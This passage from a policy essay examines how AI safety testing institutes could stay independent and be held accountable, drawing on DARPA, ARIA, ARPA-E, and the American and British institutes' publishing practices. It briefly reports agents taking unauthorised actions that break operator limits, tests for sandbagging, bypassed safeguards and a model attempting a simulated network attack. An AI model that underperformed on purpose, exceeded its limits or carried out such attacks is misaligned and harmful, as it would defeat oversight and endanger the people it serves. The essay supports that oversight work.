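A tester with the power to compel companies may still not be independent of politicians. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, which also makes industrial policy and negotiates with foreign governments. The Commission's leaders could have reasons to delay an unwelcome finding about a European company they hope will succeed, or about an American one during a trade dispute.

Congress has considered a different form of compulsion in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. The bill would provide for audits of leading developers and require them to publish transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Audits could give the public more information without adding to the American center's work. But if developers chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have much the same reason to avoid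 offending them as a tester who relies on voluntary access does.

The institute would probably be freest to report bad news if a separate regulator enforced its right of access to models. If a developer refused or stalled when asked for a model, the regulator could order it to cooperate and fine it if it didn't. The institute's testers would not have to bargain for access or decide on penalties, so they could keep working informally with the company's engineers. The law would need to cover the most capable models before release, which the EU's power generally doesn't. It would also have to keep ministers from using the regulator to reward a friendly company or punish a hostile one.

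Neither Britain nor the United States has such a law. Until they pass one, their institutes could at least write agreements that let developers correct factual errors and ask for trade secrets or dangerous details to be removed, but not veto a conclusion. The agreements could also set a minimum testing period and require several months' notice before a developer withdraws. If the notice period were six months, a company angry about one report would still have to submit any model it planned to release during that time. These promises might be hard to enforce in court, but a developer that broke one would have to explain why.

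## What must the institute disclose, and who audits it?

An institute that is free to reach its own conclusions still needs someone to check them, and outsiders can do this before or after it acts. Prior approval can prevent harm, but it delays every decision, including good ones. Later scrutiny takes less time because reviewers can concentrate on decisions that look wrong, but it comes too late to prevent harm. ARPA-style agencies rely mostly on later scrutiny. A program manager needs a few superiors to approve a program, and answers to auditors, legislators and outside reviewers once it is running.

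Prior approval is worth the wait when the losses it prevents, on average, exceed the cost of the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-week review costs a team £20,000 in lost time. If a £100,000 experiment has a 10% chance of being a waste that reviewers would have spotted, the review saves £10,000 on average and isn't worth holding. If an experiment has a 1% chance of doing £10 million of damage to outsiders, and the review would prevent it, the review saves £100,000 on average and the team should wait. An institute should therefore get approval before it connects a powerful agent to the internet or publishes details that could help an attacker, because it can't undo either.

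Later scrutiny only works if the people doing it know what happened and can act on what they learn. Rost takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders must be able to observe what a body did, a competent forum must be able to make it justify its conduct, and the forum must be able to impose consequences.

### Congress and Total Information Awareness

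In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. Its main program, Total Information Awareness, was research into software that would search many databases at once for signs of a planned terrorist attack. The databases might include records of Americans' travel, purchases and communications.

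Few people outside the government noticed the program until newspapers wrote about it that November. In February 2003 Congress threatened to cut off the money unless the Pentagon explained the program within 90 days, and barred the government from using the system on Americans without new legislation. DARPA sent its explanation in May and changed the program's name from Total Information Awareness to Terrorism Information Awareness. In July two senators publicized another of the office's projects, a market in which traders would bet on political events in the Middle East. The Pentagon canceled the market within a day, and Poindexter resigned in August. In September Congress stopped funding the program and closed the office.

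All three of Bovens's conditions were eventually met, but the first depended on the press. That December, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that DARPA should have paid more attention to privacy while developing the technology. An early privacy review might have saved the program, even if it delayed the work by a few weeks.

Congress could act slowly without doing much harm because the program was still research. A safety institute's mistaken report on a model could cause harm in much less time than the ten months between the newspaper stories and the end of funding. Congress also didn't end the program completely. It let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex, so the public could no longer follow the work it had just objected to. Journalists later reported that parts of the work had moved to the National Security Agency.

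### ARIA's exemption from information requests

Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Act when it created the agency in 2022. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small staff and slow an agency meant to move quickly.

Opposition parties and the Campaign for Freedom of Information objected to ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act because the agency would spend hundreds of millions of pounds of public money, and because DARPA, its model, has to answer requests under the American equivalent. The Act already allows authorities to withhold commercially sensitive information and to refuse requests that would take too long.

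The burden of answering requests was probably smaller than ministers implied. Most public bodies outside central government can refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours to answer. If ARIA received 100 requests a year and each took the full 18 hours, answering them would take 1,800 hours, about one full-time job. However, the limit excludes time spent deciding what to withhold and blacking it out, which can take longer than finding the documents.

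ARIA still has to send Parliament an annual report and accounts, which the head of the National Audit Office audits. It also publishes its programs' aims, its calls for proposals and the teams it funds, and people can ask the science department for any information it holds about ARIA. Some of ARIA's voluntary disclosures are candid. For example, its account of the canceled Safeguarded AI competition included the program director's admission that stopping early had been someone else's idea. But nobody outside the agency can make it release the emails behind a decision it would prefer not to discuss.

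The exemption does limited harm at a research funder, because anyone can eventually see whether its technologies work. It would do more harm at a testing institute. UK AISI isn't exempt, because it is part of the science department, which the Act covers. The department can still refuse requests on grounds such as national security and commercial confidentiality, which could apply to much of the institute's most important evidence.

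### How the National Academies judged ARPA-E

ARPA-E's auditors had to assess a different kind of secret, the agency's records of rejected proposals and reviewers' scores. The 2007 law that created the agency also provided for the National Academies to evaluate it after several years. The Academies' committee interviewed current and former staff, studied individual projects, and had researchers analyze the agency's internal data and the publications and patents that came from its awards.

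The committee reported in 2017 that ARPA-E was making progress toward its goals and showed no sign of failing. About a quarter of the teams ARPA-E funded had attracted further money to continue their work. The committee advised against major reform and warned that pressure to show quick successes would do harm. It also wanted the agency to track its projects' outcomes better.

The committee could reasonably judge whether ARPA-E was well run, but it could not say whether the agency had transformed energy, and more time would have helped only a little. Suppose one agency produces a transformational technology from one project in 500, and a worse agency from one in 1,000. ARPA-E had finished 165 projects by the end of 2015. After that many projects, the better agency would have no successes 72% of the time, and the worse one 85%. An auditor who saw no successes would learn almost nothing about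 which agency it was.

A testing institute is easier to audit than an ARPA-style agency in one respect, because reviewers can repeat its work instead of waiting decades for a rare success. Suppose an institute issues 100 reports, five of which contain a serious error. If reviewers recheck 20 at random, they have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. They would need access to the models and the original transcripts, and they might share the institute's blind spots.

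### What the American center stopped publishing

Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal on June 9, 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the American center to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out the president's June order on access to new models, and the center would keep testing models internally.

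The center had published little about American models before the instruction, which made its habit of publishing selectively closer to a rule. In early May it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations (UPI, 2026), but only a few had led to public reports. Its best-known reports on individual American models were from late 2024 and covered joint tests with Britain of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

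Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios in June to let the center publish where possible. His office argued that open findings help other researchers, and that publishing the flaws the center found in DeepSeek's models had let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for the specific justification for blocking the reports and for removing documents about the center's testing agreements with companies (Khanna, 2026). Khanna also complained that the center had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI plan to study the subject and publish "as appropriate". Fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons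 doesn't obviously explain that omission.

Khanna wanted answers by September 1. Members of the minority party can ask a department for documents but usually can't force it to provide them. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). She was complaining about the whole department and did not mention the center.

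The halt was narrower than ABC News suggested in November, when it wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research". The center published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, and one of Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI, six days later. NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It lists no new report devoted to an American model. Results for American models now appear mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2's cyber abilities with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then five months old.

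The Kimi K3 assessment is a good test of the security argument. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The center published these findings four days before the developer's deadline for releasing the model for anyone to download. If that was safe, a similar summary for a closed American model should usually be safe too, since its developer can still fix the safeguards. The administration might reply that the best American models are more dangerous. They reached step 28.5 on average in the same assessment, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3, and a detailed report could tell a foreign government which model was worth stealing. That risk justifies leaving out details, but not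 withholding every finding.

The administration has also kept the rules for testing secret. It finalized its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, outsiders can't tell what the government has promised companies about publishing results.

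Yet the center's own advice favors openness. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which the center wrote with two security agencies, sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The last practice is to share information publicly.

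### What the British institute publishes and withholds

UK AISI publishes much more, including results for named American models and, in August, an account of its own failed test. In May 2024 it also released Inspect, its free software for building and running evaluations. Anyone can use Inspect to run a published test on another model or to look for mistakes in how the institute scores answers.

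Even with open software, outsiders can't check every result, because they can't repeat private tests. The Kimi K3 assessment used both public and private tests. An outside team could repeat ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in exploiting real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and on which Kimi K3 scored 32%.

UK AISI sometimes leaves out model names as well. In its first published results, in May 2024, it identified five models only by colors. That protected the developers' goodwill. The results still showed that people could easily get past the models' safeguards, but they were no use to a company choosing between the five models.

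Developers often see findings before the public does, so that they can fix faults. UK AISI does not appear to have published a general rule on whether developers may also comment on a draft or ask for changes. Letting them comment is useful because an engineer may notice that the testers used the wrong settings. But readers should know when a developer has commented. The institute could state in each report whether the developer saw a draft and what it asked to remove, in general terms if the material is dangerous.

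In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee asked the next government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarize what it found, and name any developers that had refused access. The committee was worried by reports that some companies had denied the institute access. It can question ministers and officials in public, but it can't make a department change a report.

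The National Audit Office audits the science department's accounts and may examine whether the institute gives good value for its £66 million a year. It could check whether the institute overpaid for computing or followed its own procedures. But an accountant cannot easily tell whether a test for sandbagging works. A financial audit would therefore leave the institute's most important product largely unexamined, and scientific reviewers would have to assess it.

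### Secrets that someone can still check

The simplest way to reconcile secrecy with scrutiny is to publish late. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tests within about seven months, after which keeping a closed model's general abilities secret is much less useful. The institute could publish by then unless a senior official gave a written reason for waiting longer. But a late report does not help a hospital or bank decide whether to use the model today, and the developer may have replaced the model before the report appears. Officials can also keep extending a delay. The American center's pause had a stated purpose but no end date, and nearly six months later the center had still not published a new report devoted to an American model.

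An institute can also publish its methods and restrict access to the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the center's draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Outside experts can use the draft to criticize a method without seeing any model's score. But publishing a sound method doesn't show that the testers followed it, or that nobody changed the conclusion.

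A hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, could help with the second problem. Changing even one word of the file produces a different string. If the institute published the hash of each secret report on the day the testers signed it, anyone could later check that the released version was the same. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the report's contents, but it also couldn't show whether the original report was right.

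Outside reviewers with security clearance could check that. They could read the full transcripts, repeat some of the tests and publish a short judgement on whether the evidence supports the institute's conclusions. UK AISI is already giving METR transcripts from the July incident. Reviewers who know enough and have no stake in the answer are hard to find, and clearance can take months. The public would also have to trust a second group whose evidence it can't see. If the institute picks the reviewers, it may pick friendly ones, so Parliament or Congress could appoint them instead, for terms that don't depend on the institute's approval.

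Confidential reports to legislators would at least put the evidence before people with power over the budget. The American and British legislatures both have committees that receive secret intelligence, but Britain's mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, so an AI institute in a science department may fall outside its usual work. Legislators rarely have the expertise to question a technical finding, so they would need advisers with security clearances. Legislators also can't easily tell anyone what they learn. In 2011 two members of the Senate intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans. They could not reveal the interpretation, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents two years later.

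An institute could publish a register of its tests, whatever else it keeps secret. Each entry would give the model, the date, the general subject, whether the developer limited the testers' access, and the reason for withholding any results. The institute might have to hold back an entry until the model's release, because disclosing that a test took place can reveal a company's plans. A register wouldn't show whether a model was safe. But if the American center had published one, Congress could have seen which of the 40 or more evaluations had never led to a public report, and asked about those specifically.
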